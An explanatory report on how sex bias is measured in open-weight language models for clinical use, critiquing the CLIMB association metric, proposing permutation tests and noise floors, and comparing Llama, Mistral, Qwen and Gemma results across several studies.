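Suppose a model has no preference for either sex, but the names in the test happen to make women's average 10% higher than men's. With another set of names, men's average might be 10% higher. Signed disparities from many such tests would average out to zero. AssocMAD removes the sign, so each of these tests gives a positive number, and their average is positive too.

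In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) prove that any noise in the group scores makes the measured mean absolute deviation, on which AssocMAD is based, larger on average than the true one. In simulations, they found the same upward error in every other summary of group differences they had identified in research papers and fairness software.

One of their simulations has 100 groups of 50 people and a model that is right 80% of the time in each group, so the true difference between groups is zero. But with so few people per group, the measured accuracies have a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50), or about 5.7 percentage points. Someone looking at the results would see some groups near 70% and others near 90%, and might well conclude that the model was unfair.

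Lum and colleagues study noise from small groups of people. With open weights, a tester can read the probabilities exactly, so the noise in an association test comes from the choice of names and prompt instead. The arithmetic is similar if we treat the forty names as a sample of all women's and men's names.

Suppose that sex has no effect on the names' probabilities, and that their standard deviation equals their mean. The average for 20 names then has a standard deviation of 1/√20, or about 22%, of the mean. The difference between two such averages has a standard deviation of about 32% of the mean. AssocMAD divides this difference by the sum of the two averages, which is about twice the mean, so the result has a standard deviation of about 0.16. The average absolute value of a normally distributed quantity centered on zero is about 0.8 times its standard deviation, so this unbiased model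 would score about 0.13 on average.

The two lowest sex-only scores in CLIMB are 0.12 for Meditron and 0.14 for Mistral Instruct v0.2. Scores of this size need a comparison point other than zero, but they don't prove that the two models are unbiased, because the actual variation among the forty names is unpublished.

Testing more diagnoses doesn't solve the problem. The same forty names follow all 91,094 neutral codes, so an unlucky choice of names affects every code.

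Lum and colleagues recommend a correction based on the variance, which has a convenient property:

expected measured variance = true variance between groups + average noise variance

A tester can estimate the last term and subtract it, treating any negative result as zero. In one test on a model that predicts who earns more than $50,000 a year, the share of high earners that the model identified seemed to differ between ethnic groups and between age groups before any correction. After a correction that also allowed for the extra noise from resampling the data, differences of zero were within the margin of error.

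### Shuffling the names

AssocMAD has no equally simple correction, but a tester can find out what an unbiased model would score by shuffling the sex labels on the names. If sex has no effect on the probabilities, it shouldn't matter which twenty names are labelled female.

1. Calculate the sex-only AssocMAD with the real labels, averaged over all the neutral diagnoses.
2. Reassign the labels at random, keeping five "female" and five "male" names within each ethnic category.
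3. Recalculate the average, using the same reassignment for every diagnosis.
4. Repeat the second and third steps 10,000 times and see how often a shuffled score is at least as high as the real one.

There are about 4 billion ways to reassign the labels under these rules, so the test uses a random sample of 10,000. If the real score is 0.14 and the shuffled scores average 0.13, there is little sign that women's names as a group differ from men's. If only 20 of the 10,000 shuffled scores reach 0.14, a difference between the sexes explains the real score much better than chance does.

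The test doesn't require running the model again, because the testers already have all 3.8 million name probabilities. An and Rudinger similarly shuffled names between groups 10,000 times to check that their classifier's accuracy wasn't due to chance.

*AgentFairBench* (2026), a benchmark of discrimination by AI agents, shuffles group labels only within sets of matched cases, because shuffling across sets would break the pairing. It also points out that the statistic has to change when the labels do. One of its measures depends only on how far apart the scores in a set are, not on which group has which score, so shuffling leaves it unchanged and the test can never find a difference. AssocMAD would also stay the same if a tester merely relabelled all the women's names as male and all the men's names as female, so the shuffle has to mix the women's and men's names.

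A positive result shows that the model treats women's and men's names differently, but not that the difference is related to a diagnosis. A model that ranks men's names first after every prompt could also produce a positive result. To find links with particular diseases, the tester must first remove this general preference.

### Removing the general preference

Kurita and colleagues correct for a model's general preference for "he" or "she" by dividing each probability by the probability after a neutral prompt. Some of their results suggest that one neutral prompt may not be enough. After the correction, BERT linked 88.5% of a set of well-paid jobs more with "he" than with "she", which fits a familiar stereotype, but it also linked 84% of technical skills, 80% of positive character traits and 79% of negative ones more with "he". These results might all reflect stereotypes, but because BERT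 linked good and bad traits with "he" almost equally often, it seems more likely that the correction didn't remove all of the general preference for "he".

The model's average score over the whole catalogue would be a safer baseline for a diagnosis than zero, and an average over diagnoses with labels of similar length and grammar might be even better.

In *Hurtful Words*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues used Kurita and colleagues' correction with 10,800 sentence templates for hypertension alone, varying the age, phrasing and abbreviations. They ran them on a model trained on scientific text, then on the same model after further training on the Boston hospital's notes. The scores are the average logarithms of the corrected probabilities:

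| Hypertension | Male words | Female words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training on hospital notes | 0.413 | 0.437 |
| After training on hospital notes | 0.440 | −0.402 |

The first difference wasn't statistically significant, but the second was. If these are natural logarithms, a gap of 0.842 means that mentioning hypertension multiplied the odds of a male word over a female one by about 2.3. Men were 55.8% of the hospital's hypertension patients, a ratio of about 1.3 to 1, and Zhang, Lu and colleagues cite evidence that the disease is about equally common in both sexes. This result is much better evidence of bias than a non-zero AssocMAD, because the disease is close to neutral, the score accounts for the general preference, and the comparison before and after training suggests that the hospital notes are the source.

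But they warn that a significant score doesn't necessarily mean that the model has an unintended bias, because many conditions are more common in one sex.

A corrected disparity can also differ from the pattern in the training text. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (Soetan, 2026) took 98 sentences from hospital notes, changed the patient's stated race and gender, and measured the probabilities of words such as "agitated" and "refused". The model predicts the word instead of the patient, so this method avoids the general preference for names. Of 32 significant differences, 21 ran in the opposite direction to the word counts in the notes. Soetan concludes that the model produces most of the bias itself, but the evidence for that is weak. If the directions were unrelated, about 16 of the 32 would disagree, and 21 isn't far enough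 above 16 to rule out chance.

### More names and more prompts

*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) points out that with a single name per group, a tester can't separate the effect of the group from that of the name. CLIMB has five, which is better but may still be too few.

Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, used 50 names for each combination of race and gender, taken from three sources with little overlap. They asked models for health, salary and legal advice and measured how much the names from each source changed the answers compared with using no name. Within each racial group, the changes from the three sources correlated at about 0.99, so with that many names, the choice of names made almost no difference.

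An association test could use 50 names per group too. Testers should choose women's and men's names with similar token counts and similar frequency in ordinary text, and include names from different generations. Averaging log probabilities instead of probabilities would also stop one very common name from dominating its group, but it would give extremely rare names more influence.

The prompt needs to be varied too, since CLIMB uses only one sentence. A tester could add prompts such as "A patient with {diagnosis} is called" and "The clinic treated {diagnosis} in a patient named". A disparity that changes direction between wordings is weak evidence of anything about the disease.

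### Measuring the noise floor

A noise floor is how much a model's answers vary when nothing about the patient has changed. A disparity can be compared with it. *Lost in Translation* measures the noise floor by rewording English test items without changing their meaning and scoring the rewordings the same way as translations. If translating an item changes the score about as much as rewording it in English does, the change may have little to do with the language.

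For an association test, a tester can also split the twenty women's names at random into two groups of ten and calculate the AssocMAD between them, then repeat this for many splits and for the men's names. Both groups in a split are the same sex, so any gap between them is name noise. Groups of ten are noisier than groups of twenty by a factor of about √2, so the tester divides the result by 1.4 before comparing it with the sex disparity.

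Task tests have another source of noise because models usually choose their words partly at random. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, measured how often a model's decisions change when the same input is run again. They ran sixteen invented cases through six models, mostly ten times each, and compared six yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to admit the patient. Answers differed in 21.5% of the comparisons between runs for Llama 3.1 8B, 9.5% for Mistral 7B and 2.5% for Qwen3 4B. If a counterfactual swap changed 20% of a model's decisions, that would be no more than the variation between unchanged runs for Llama, but about twice that variation for Mistral.

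It would be a mistake to conclude that a result below the floor shows fairness. Let p be the probability that the model says yes to the male version of a case and p′ the probability for the female version. Two runs of the male version disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is its floor. Bellibatlu and colleagues show that when the tester runs each version once,

expected rate of changed answers = average of the two floors + (p′ − p)²

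If p is 0.3 and p′ is 0.4, the floors are 0.42 and 0.48, which average 0.45. The expected rate of changed answers is 0.46. A difference of ten percentage points between women and men, which could matter a great deal to patients, therefore raises the rate only one percentage point above the average floor.

This rate ignores direction, much as AssocMAD does. Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend counting how many decisions change from yes to no when the patient's sex changes from male to female, and how many change from no to yes. If sex has no effect, the two counts should be about equal. They also advise reporting a floor for each type of decision, because their main model's floors ranged from 2.2% for intensive care to 17.9% for caution about controlled drugs. The question about controlled drugs included no criteria, so its vagueness may explain some of the disagreement.

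The score also depends on the model's settings. At a temperature of 0, where the software always picks the most likely token, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B no longer gave different answers when the same prompt was repeated. But if a hospital runs a model at its default settings, testers should measure it at those settings, because a temperature of 0 can turn a slight lean toward one answer into that answer every time.

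An association test has no such randomness. A signed disparity also changes in proportion to the underlying difference rather than its square, so small effects are easier to detect if the names and prompts are good enough.

### Cues other than names

Names are only one way to signal a person's sex. Tonneau and colleagues compared them with explicit labels such as "a Black male" and with earlier conversations from real users of each group. For race, they also used dialect. They ran a total of 14.8 million prompts on Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo2 7B and GPT-5.2, using questions whose answers shouldn't depend on race or gender.

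In eight of the nine combinations of model and type of advice, at least one cue clearly favoured men and another clearly favoured women. A tester who used a single cue would have disagreed with the majority of the cues 22.6% of the time. Names never contradicted the majority on gender.

Names may still be a weak signal of sex. When Tonneau and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 to infer the user's race, it identified 99.4% of Black users from an explicit label but at most 11.2% from a name. First names probably reveal sex much more reliably than race, but some of CLIMB's names could be unfamiliar to a model or common among both sexes. If so, the test would understate how strongly the model links diseases with sex.

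Explicit words such as "woman" and "man" leave no doubt about sex, but they can trigger the cautious behaviour that Zhang and colleagues wanted to avoid. The result of a test that uses only two words also depends heavily on those particular words. Tonneau and colleagues advise using several cues and reporting the result for each, along with the range, instead of a single average.

An association test could compare names, pronouns and phrases such as "a female patient" after the same diagnosis. If all three shifted towards the same sex, by more than they do for other diagnoses and by more than the noise floor, a quirk of the names would no longer plausibly explain the result. If there were also good evidence that the disease is equally common in both sexes, there would be a strong case for calling the model biased.

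## How do open-weight model families compare?

CLIMB's scores give no good reason to prefer either Llama or Mistral over the other. Zhang and colleagues published a sex-only AssocMAD for each of their thirteen models, and the scores differ much more within each family than between the two. All thirteen models came out in 2023 or 2024, and both developers have since released newer generations.

| Model | Built on | Sex-only AssocMAD |
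| --- | --- | --- |
| Meditron 7B (medically adapted) | Llama 2 | 0.12 |
| Mistral Instruct v0.2 7B | Mistral | 0.14 |
| Llama 3 Instruct 8B | Llama 3 | 0.17 |
| Mistral Instruct v0.1 7B | Mistral | 0.19 |
| OpenBioLLM 8B (medically adapted) | Llama 3 | 0.19 |
| BioMistral DARE 7B (medically adapted) | Mistral | 0.21 |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | Llama 2 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3 Instruct 70B | Llama 3 | 0.25 |
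| Mistral Instruct v0.3 7B | Mistral | 0.32 |
| Mistral Instruct v0.1 46.7B | Mistral | 0.36 |
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | Llama 2 | 0.39 |
| Asclepius 7B (medically adapted) | Llama 2 | 0.39 |
| Llama 2 Chat 13B | Llama 2 | 0.53 |

### Llama against Mistral

If we leave out the medically adapted models, the four Mistral models average 0.25 and the five Llama models average 0.31. The 0.06 gap is small compared with the spread within each family, which is 0.22 for Mistral and 0.36 for Llama. Llama 2 Chat 13B accounts for nearly all of the gap. Without it, the Llama average falls to 0.26.

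The gap is weak evidence that the two groups differ. The nine scores can be split into a group of four and a group of five in 126 ways. In 68 of these, the two averages differ by at least as much as the real ones do, so a random split would produce a gap at least this large more than half the time.

A claim about model families has a sample of only nine models. Each score is based on 91,094 diagnoses, but these provide no information about how another Llama or Mistral model would score.

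Scores can differ widely even between consecutive versions of a model. The score rises from 0.14 for Mistral Instruct v0.2 to 0.32 for v0.3, which is the same size. In Cross-Care, models' associations followed the training text regardless of model size or design. If that is also true here, an increase this large probably reflects a change in which names the model prefers rather than in what it has learned about thousands of diseases.

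### Newer and older versions

Zhang and colleagues compare the most recent small model in each family and find Llama 3 Instruct 8B less biased than Mistral Instruct v0.3, at 0.17 against 0.32. The ranking would reverse with Mistral v0.2, which scores 0.14. The two models are much closer on the eight-group scores, which combine sex and ethnicity, at 0.36 for the Llama model and 0.41 for Mistral v0.3. With only two names per group, these scores are 0.56 and 0.58.

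Llama 3 8B did worse overall than Mistral v0.3 on the sex-specific diagnoses, so its lower score doesn't make it the better medical model.

The paper also says Llama 3 controls sex bias better than Llama 2, but this is true only of the small models, where the score falls from 0.39 to 0.17. At 70 billion parameters, the score rises slightly, from 0.22 to 0.25. Llama 3 70B also has a higher eight-group score than Llama 2 70B at every number of names tested, from one to five per group.

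Comparing the smallest Llama 2 model with the largest Llama 3 model gives a less stable result, because the order depends on the number of names per group. With five names, Llama 2 Chat 7B has an eight-group score of 0.77 and Llama 3 Instruct 70B has 0.49, an apparent improvement. With fewer names, the newer model scores higher, at 0.73 against 0.55 with two names and 0.86 against 0.76 with one. Zhang and colleagues don't publish sex-only scores for smaller sets of names, so readers can't check whether the sex-only order reverses too.

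### Larger and smaller models

The effect of size is just as uneven.

| Step up in size | Change in sex-only AssocMAD |
| --- | --- |
| Mistral Instruct v0.1, 7B to 46.7B | 0.19 to 0.36 |
| Llama 2 Chat, 7B to 13B | 0.39 to 0.53 |
| Llama 2 Chat, 13B to 70B | 0.53 to 0.22 |
| Llama 3 Instruct, 8B to 70B | 0.17 to 0.25 |

Zhang and colleagues are right that greater size "does not necessarily mitigate bias." They also conclude that it may make bias worse, and suggest this is because larger models are more complex and see more varied training data. But Llama 2 Chat 70B, the largest of the three Llama 2 models, has the lowest score, and their list of examples omits it.

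The Mistral models differ in architecture as well as size. The 46.7-billion-parameter model is a "mixture of experts", which sends each token through only some of its parameters, while the 7B model uses all of its parameters for every token.

Llama 2 Chat 13B has the worst sex-only score and the worst eight-group score with one, two, four or five names per group. With three names, the 7B version scores worse, at 0.87 against 0.83. By contrast, the increases for Mistral v0.1 and Llama 3 appear with every number of names, so one or two unusual names are less likely to explain them.

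### Medically adapted models

According to Zhang and colleagues, training on medical text that contains wrong associations may add bias. Their examples are BioMistral and OpenBioLLM, which both score worse than the general models they come from. On sex alone, the differences are tiny:

| Adapted model | Its score | General model used for comparison | Its score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BioMistral DARE 7B | 0.21 | Mistral Instruct v0.1 7B | 0.19 |
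| OpenBioLLM 8B | 0.19 | Llama 3 Instruct 8B | 0.17 |
| Asclepius 7B | 0.39 | Llama 2 Chat 7B | 0.39 |
| Meditron 7B | 0.12 | Llama 2 Chat 7B | 0.39 |

OpenBioLLM scores much worse than Llama 3 on the eight-group measure (0.55 against 0.36), but most of the difference comes from ethnicity. On ethnicity alone, OpenBioLLM scores 0.45 and Llama 3 scores 0.19. The slight improvement the paper reports for Asclepius also comes from ethnicity. BioMistral's developers trained Mistral on medical papers and merged the result with the original model, so it isn't surprising that the two behave alike.

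Only Meditron differs much on sex from its comparison model, Llama 2 Chat 7B. Both models started as Llama 2 7B, but Meditron's developers trained it further on medical articles, while Meta trained Llama 2 Chat 7B to hold conversations. Meditron's lower score could therefore come from the medical articles or from the lack of chat training. Testing plain Llama 2 7B would help separate the two, but CLIMB doesn't include that model.

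### After CLIMB

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of CLIMB's association test on newer models. *Guilt by Association* (2026) uses the most similar method among recent work and covers Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B v0.3 and Qwen 2.5 7B. It gives a model a sentence such as "Someone walked past a cosmetics store" and uses the next-token probabilities to calculate one number for the imbalance between female and male. It tests each model before and after instruction tuning, which is the comparison missing for Meditron. But the sentences are about shops, hobbies, jobs and sports, so the results can't update CLIMB's scores for diagnoses.

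Other studies have compared model families on different tasks, still with neutrality as the target. Two of them use material from real patients or people in care.

### Guessing gender from a social history

*Investigating Gender Stereotypes in Large Language Models via Social Determinants of Health* (Ngo, Bazoge and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models by having them guess patients' gender from the parts of French hospital notes that describe the patients' lives. The 958 notes, 52% of them about men, included details such as occupation, marital status, housing, smoking and drinking. To remove gender clues in French grammar, the researchers turned each note into a list of neutral entries. For example, "Lives with his wife" became "living with others: yes", and a nurse's occupation was written as "infirmier/infirmière", the male and female forms together.

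The models answered on a scale from 1 (female) through 4 (uncertain) to 7 (male). The target was 4 for every patient. If r is a model's answer, then

bias score = ± √(average of (r − 4)²)

The score is positive if the answers lean male overall and negative if they lean female. A model that always answers "uncertain" scores 0, and the maximum is 3. Squaring gives extra weight to confident answers. A model that answers 5, "possibly male", for every patient scores 1. A model that answers "uncertain" for nine patients in ten and a definite "male" for the tenth scores 0.95, almost the same.

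The researchers also ran four of the models on 100 patients with both the full text and the neutral entries:

| Model | Full text | Neutral entries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.51 | 2.25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.48 | 1.56 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.34 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1.88 | 0.96 |

The full text usually makes the patient's gender obvious, so the high scores in the first column aren't a fault. The important result is how far the score falls once those clues are removed. Qwen2.5 7B's confidence drops sharply, as it should, while Llama 3.1 8B's stays almost as high and its answers lean towards men.

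In these results, models differ more between families than within them. The two Llama models average 1.91 and the two Qwen models 0.97, a gap of 0.94. The Llama models are 0.69 apart, and the Qwen models are almost level. With two models per family, this is only suggestive, but the family difference is clearer than any in CLIMB.

Mistral doesn't fit the pattern. Ngo and colleagues found that its two models, the 7B v0.3 and the 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small, behaved differently. They suggest the reason may be vocabulary size, which is about 33,000 tokens for v0.3 and about 131,000 for Mistral Small. But the two models also differ in size and training, and Llama and Qwen have very different scores despite fairly similar vocabularies.

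They also report that smaller models guess more confidently. That is true of Llama, which scored 2.25 at 8B and 1.65 at 70B on the full set of patients, but the two Qwen models differ by only 0.01 on the sample. In CLIMB, the effect of size within Llama 3 is reversed, with the small model scoring lower, although the exact versions differ.

The three medically adapted models had slightly higher scores than the general ones. Two of them, OpenBioLLM and Med42, come from Llama 3 70B, but the researchers compared them with the later Llama 3.3 70B. Some of the difference could therefore come from Meta's changes between versions. The third, HuatuoGPT, can be compared directly with Qwen2.5 72B.

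Models with similar scores can show different stereotypes. Most models linked manual workers with men, and office and service employees with women. Being married or in a relationship strongly influenced Qwen2.5 7B's guesses but not those of the other eight models, including the 72B version, which had nearly the same score.

### Is "uncertain" the right answer?

It is debatable whether a perfect model should answer "uncertain" every time. The prompt tells the model to determine the patient's gender, and some jobs are held mostly by women or mostly by men. If 85% of nurses are women, "probably female" is a sensible reply about a nurse. The same objection applies to a zero target for lupus. Scoring answers by their distance from "uncertain" treats accurate guesses and stereotypes alike. The hospital's data include each patient's gender, so the researchers could have checked whether the patients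 a model called "probably male" were mostly men.

The score also depends heavily on the instructions. When Ngo and colleagues told the models to ignore grammatical signs of gender, Qwen answered "uncertain" every time, which would give it a perfect score. Llama didn't follow the instructions in about 80% of its responses, and answered "uncertain" in 15% and "male" in 5%. A hospital that never asks a model to guess a patient's gender might therefore see little of the difference between the two families.

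The researchers gave the same task to nine people at a French university, using 100 of the patients. Five relied on stereotypes and four mostly stayed neutral. The people and the models shared some associations, such as linking workers with men and homemakers with women.

### Summarising care records

Neutrality is easier to defend when a model only has to summarise a record. If two records differ only in the person's sex, good summaries should mention the same illnesses, however common those illnesses are in women and men.

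In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) applied this idea to real records from a London local authority describing the needs of 617 older people (361 women and 256 men). Rickman made a male and a female version of each record, leaving out those that mentioned domestic violence or sex-specific body parts. Four models then summarised both versions at six length limits: Llama 3 8B, Google's Gemma 7B, and two models from 2019, Meta's BART and Google's T5.

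Rickman counted how often the summaries used words from several themes:

| Theme | Gemma, women | Gemma, men | Llama 3, women | Llama 3, men |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 | 13,696 | 13,618 |
| Mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 | 2,930 | 2,912 |
| Physical appearance | 1,832 | 2,014 | 1,854 | 1,844 |

Gemma used about 5% more physical health words and 8% more mental health words for men than for women. Its differences in all three rows were statistically significant, while none of Llama 3's were. Gemma also called men "disabled" 18 times and women once, although the records used the word equally often for both. In one pair of summaries, a man had "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while the woman with the same record had "subsequent health complications".

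These differences came from omitted rather than invented information. Rickman checked the summaries for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases of invented information across all four models. A care manager reading Gemma's summaries might conclude that a man needs more help than a woman with identical needs.

A company's newer model can be better or worse than its older one. After correction for multiple testing, 21 words differed significantly by sex in summaries by Meta's older model, BART, and none did in Llama 3's. Google's models got worse, with the number rising from 2 for T5 to 34 for Gemma.

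The comparison may have favoured Llama 3, because Rickman also used it to correct the original records and produce the sex-swapped versions. A model may well be more consistent when it summarises text it has rewritten. Rickman removed pairs whose sentence or word counts didn't match, which protects against accidental changes but doesn't remove this possible advantage. A repeat with about 400 synthetic notes gave similar results for both models. But the study tested only one current model from each developer, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B, so it can't establish how the two families differ.

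### A test of newer models

Bolzoni and Capraro (2026), in *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, tested ten newer models, including four from Meta, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek, on a non-medical task. Given short phrases in the style of a schoolchild, such as one about a favourite doll or action figure, each model generated a name, age and gender for the imagined writer.

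The published index measures how often a model goes against the stereotype, separately for 20 feminine and 20 masculine phrases. It is easier to compare the models after converting the index into the share of writers who are girls, with non-binary writers counting as half:

| Model | Girls, feminine phrases | Girls, masculine phrases | Girls overall | Gap between phrase types |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
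| Llama 4 Scout | 84% | 20% | 52% | 64 points |
| Mistral Small 4 | 84% | 39% | 62% | 45 points |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 69% | 4% | 36% | 65 points |
| Qwen3.6 | 75% | 0% | 38% | 75 points |

In the last two columns, "Girls overall" measures a model's general preference, and the gap measures how strongly it follows the phrases. Three phrases of each type state the writer's gender outright, so even a model with no stereotypes should have a gap of about 15 points.

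Llama 4 Scout has almost no general preference for either sex but follows the stereotypes strongly. Mistral Small 4 has a general preference for girls but the smallest gap. Bolzoni and Capraro test only the general preference, so they find no significant asymmetry for Llama and a significant one for the other three. Ranking the models from smallest gap to largest would put Mistral first.

Their second task shows that a model can reach zero disparity without good judgement. They asked models whether it is acceptable to abuse or torture a woman, or a man, to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. Llama 4 Scout strongly disagreed in all 200 of its answers, while DeepSeek V4-Flash strongly agreed in all 200. Both models treated women and men alike, but at least one of them must be badly wrong.

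### Do the rankings agree?

The ranking of model families varies between tests. Llama 3 8B had the third-lowest sex score of the thirteen models in CLIMB and showed no significant difference in Rickman's summaries, but its close successor, Llama 3.1 8B, was the most biased of the four models in the table from Ngo and colleagues. Qwen2.5 was the most neutral family on the French notes, but Qwen3.6 followed the stereotypes most closely of the four newer models above.

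These results can be consistent with one another. A model may guess confidently that an unidentified factory worker is a man and still summarise a woman's record accurately when the record states her sex. Guessing a missing sex and responding to a stated one are different tasks, and CLIMB's association test measures neither directly. For a hospital choosing a model to write summaries, Rickman's kind of test is more relevant than the other two.

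### What a fair comparison would need

A claim about families needs many models from each. The general models in CLIMB vary around their family averages with a standard deviation of about 0.13. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.06 between two families, a tester would need roughly

2 × 2.8² × 0.13² / 0.06² ≈ 74

independent models per family. Versions of one model aren't independent, so the real requirement is probably higher. A gap as large as the one between Llama and Qwen on the French notes would take far fewer. For small gaps, it is more practical to compare the particular models that a hospital might install.

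The models chosen from each family should be similar in size and age and have had the same kind of training, so that a chat model is compared with another chat model. Each medically adapted model should be compared with the exact model it was adapted from. If a language model is needed to rewrite the test cases, it should come from a family that isn't being compared.

The settings matter as much as the choice of model. Young and Matthews tested 24 configurations of 17 models on pain cases, including 50 written by a clinician, and varied the patient's race and sex. They ran one model, Gemma 3 12B, both on their own computer in a compressed 4-bit form and through a cloud provider at 16-bit precision. With race and sex stated, the compressed copy recommended the high opioid dose for a White man in 6% of responses and the cloud copy in 31%. The software and prompt format also differed, so compression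 may not be the cause, but results from one copy can't be assumed to apply to the other.

The study found similar variation within families. For the same patient, Llama 3.2 3B chose the high dose in 93% of responses and Llama 3.3 70B in 34%. No difference between patient groups remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons across the whole study.

Testers should use the same names for every model, and more than one or two per group. In one part of the study by Young and Matthews, Gemma 3 12B seemed to rate White men's pain slightly lower than other groups' pain. Almost all of the difference came from one of the two White men's names, Greg Baker. The other groups' pain scores were on average 0.133 points higher than Greg Baker's, but only 0.010 points higher than Todd Walsh's. A tester who had used only Greg Baker would have reported a bias that the results for Todd Walsh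 don't support.

Researchers comparing models should also check that each one can do the task. On the six shorter cases that Young and Matthews wrote with an AI model's help, Llama 3.2 3B gave each case the same pain score for every patient and on every repeat. Its disparity in pain scores was therefore exactly zero, and a ranking by disparity alone would have put it first. But on the 50 clinician-written cases, it matched the clinician's answer on opioids only 5% of the time, compared with 85% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with its reasoning switched off. This is a rough measure of quality, because the clinician's answer was the low dose in every case.

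## Do the disparities reach the diagnoses that models give?

Some models give different clinical answers when only the patient's sex changes, but the differences are mostly small, and association scores poorly predict which models have them. A model's answers also vary when nothing about the patient has changed, and several of the studies that report large effects didn't measure this variation.

### Turning men into women in hospital records

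In CLIMB's task test, each model listed diagnoses for 199 white men admitted to a Boston hospital. Zhang and colleagues then changed the stated sex, pronouns and titles to female and repeated the request. A program matched each diagnosis to the ICD-10-CM code with the most similar description.

The score is the change in recall, the share of a patient's recorded diagnoses that the model finds. Zhang and colleagues chose recall because they consider a missed disease the more serious error. They averaged it over the five levels of the code hierarchy.

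On the sex-neutral cases, about 152 of the 199, changing the patient to a woman lowered OpenBioLLM's recall by 5.00 points and raised Meditron's by 0.50, with the other models in between. Both are medically adapted models that could barely do the task, with recall starting at about 5% for OpenBioLLM and 1.5% for Meditron. OpenBioLLM's recall fell almost to zero when the patient became a woman, but over the full set of cases it fell just as far when the patient became a Black, Hispanic or Asian man, and it rose when only the insurance type changed. A bias against women wouldn't produce this pattern, so I suspect that something about the edited prompts broke the model's answers or the program that read them.

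The results are clearer for the nine general models. Zhang and colleagues report no reruns of unchanged prompts, but they did switch the patient's insurance to Medicaid or Medicare, which they expect not to affect the diagnosis. The last column of the table gives the larger of the two resulting changes, ignoring direction, as a rough noise floor.

| Model | Sex-only AssocMAD | Change in recall, man to woman (points) | Larger change from insurance (points) |
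| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral Instruct v0.1 7B | 0.19 | −3.93 | 0.90 |
| Mistral Instruct v0.2 7B | 0.14 | −2.83 | 0.30 |
| Mistral Instruct v0.3 7B | 0.32 | −1.16 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3 Instruct 8B | 0.17 | −0.91 | 0.28 |
| Llama 2 Chat 13B | 0.53 | −0.73 | 0.27 |
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | 0.39 | −0.45 | 0.41 |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | 0.22 | −0.29 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3 Instruct 70B | 0.25 | +0.22 | 0.09 |
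| Mistral Instruct v0.1 46.7B | 0.36 | −0.14 | 0.76 |

The two oldest small Mistral models stand out. Version 0.1's recall was about a sixth lower for women than for men, a change more than four times the larger insurance effect. For the 46.7-billion-parameter Mistral model and two of the Llama 2 models, changing the patient's sex had about the same effect as changing the insurance, or a smaller one. The comparison is only approximate because the insurance figures cover all 199 cases and changing the insurance alters fewer words.

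Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the changes were not statistically significant. They put more weight on the direction of the changes, because recall fell for nearly every model. Eight of the nine general models did worse on the women. If each model were a separate coin toss, a split at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time. But all nine were tested on the same cases, and several are versions of one another, so the evidence is weaker than the 4% figure implies.

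Another problem is that every female patient in the test comes from a real man's record with the sex changed, so the rest of the note still describes a man's admission. A model might do worse on these records because the patient is a woman or because the edit made the record less consistent. Repeating the test with real women's records changed to male would separate these explanations. Accuracy should rise after the change if the model is worse at diagnosing women, and fall if the inconsistencies cause the errors.

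The other 47 cases contain at least one diagnosis that only men can have. Recall should fall on these when the patient is changed to a woman, because a good model would stop suggesting prostate disease. It fell by an average of 0.9 points across the nine models, compared with 1.1 points on the sex-neutral cases. A male-only diagnosis is often one of many in a record, which limits how far recall can fall. Even so, the test barely detects this expected change, so it is weak evidence about small unwanted changes on the sex-neutral cases.

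### Do association scores predict the task results?

In the table, the models with the highest AssocMAD do not show the largest changes in recall, so the association test would not have worked as an early warning for these models. The two models with the largest changes have two of the three lowest association scores. Llama 2 Chat 13B has by far the highest association score, and its recall changed by less than a point.

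Ranking the nine models on each measure, ignoring the direction of the change in recall, gives a rank correlation of −0.5, where 1 would mean the same order and −1 the reverse. Measuring the change as a percentage of each model's original recall leaves the order, and so the correlation, unchanged. Adding the four medically adapted models changes the correlation to about −0.36.

Nine models are too few to establish a negative relationship, since two unrelated rankings of nine items would have a correlation at least this far from zero about one time in six. Still, the figures don't support choosing a model by its association score to get diagnoses that are more even between the sexes.

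Kristian Lum and several colleagues found a similar result outside medicine in 2025. They compared standard next-word tests of gender and occupation with longer texts of the kind users request, such as bedtime stories. Scores on the standard tests did not correlate significantly with bias in the longer texts.

The relationship in CLIMB is likely to be weak for three reasons. The association scores seem to come largely from a general preference for certain names, which is no reason to expect different diagnoses for women. A hospital note also contains hundreds of words about symptoms and test results, which could easily outweigh a weak link between a disease and one sex. Finally, the two scores cover different diagnoses, because AssocMAD averages over all diagnoses in the catalogue while recall depends only on the diseases these patients had.

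Average recall can also hide changes. Suppose that after the switch to female, a model misses a diagnosis it had found in ten patients but finds one it had missed in ten others. Twenty patients have received different answers, yet average recall may be the same. To detect such changes, researchers have to compare each patient's answers before and after the switch.

### Counting changed answers

Tsintsiper and colleagues tested gpt-4o-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek's chat model on their 50 vignettes, which clinicians had written so that the patient's sex should be uninformative. Of the four, only DeepSeek's model comes from an open-weight family. Each model ranked five possible diagnoses for the male and female versions of each vignette, ten times per version. The researchers then took each diagnosis's median rank over the ten runs and kept the five best-ranked diagnoses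 as the final list.

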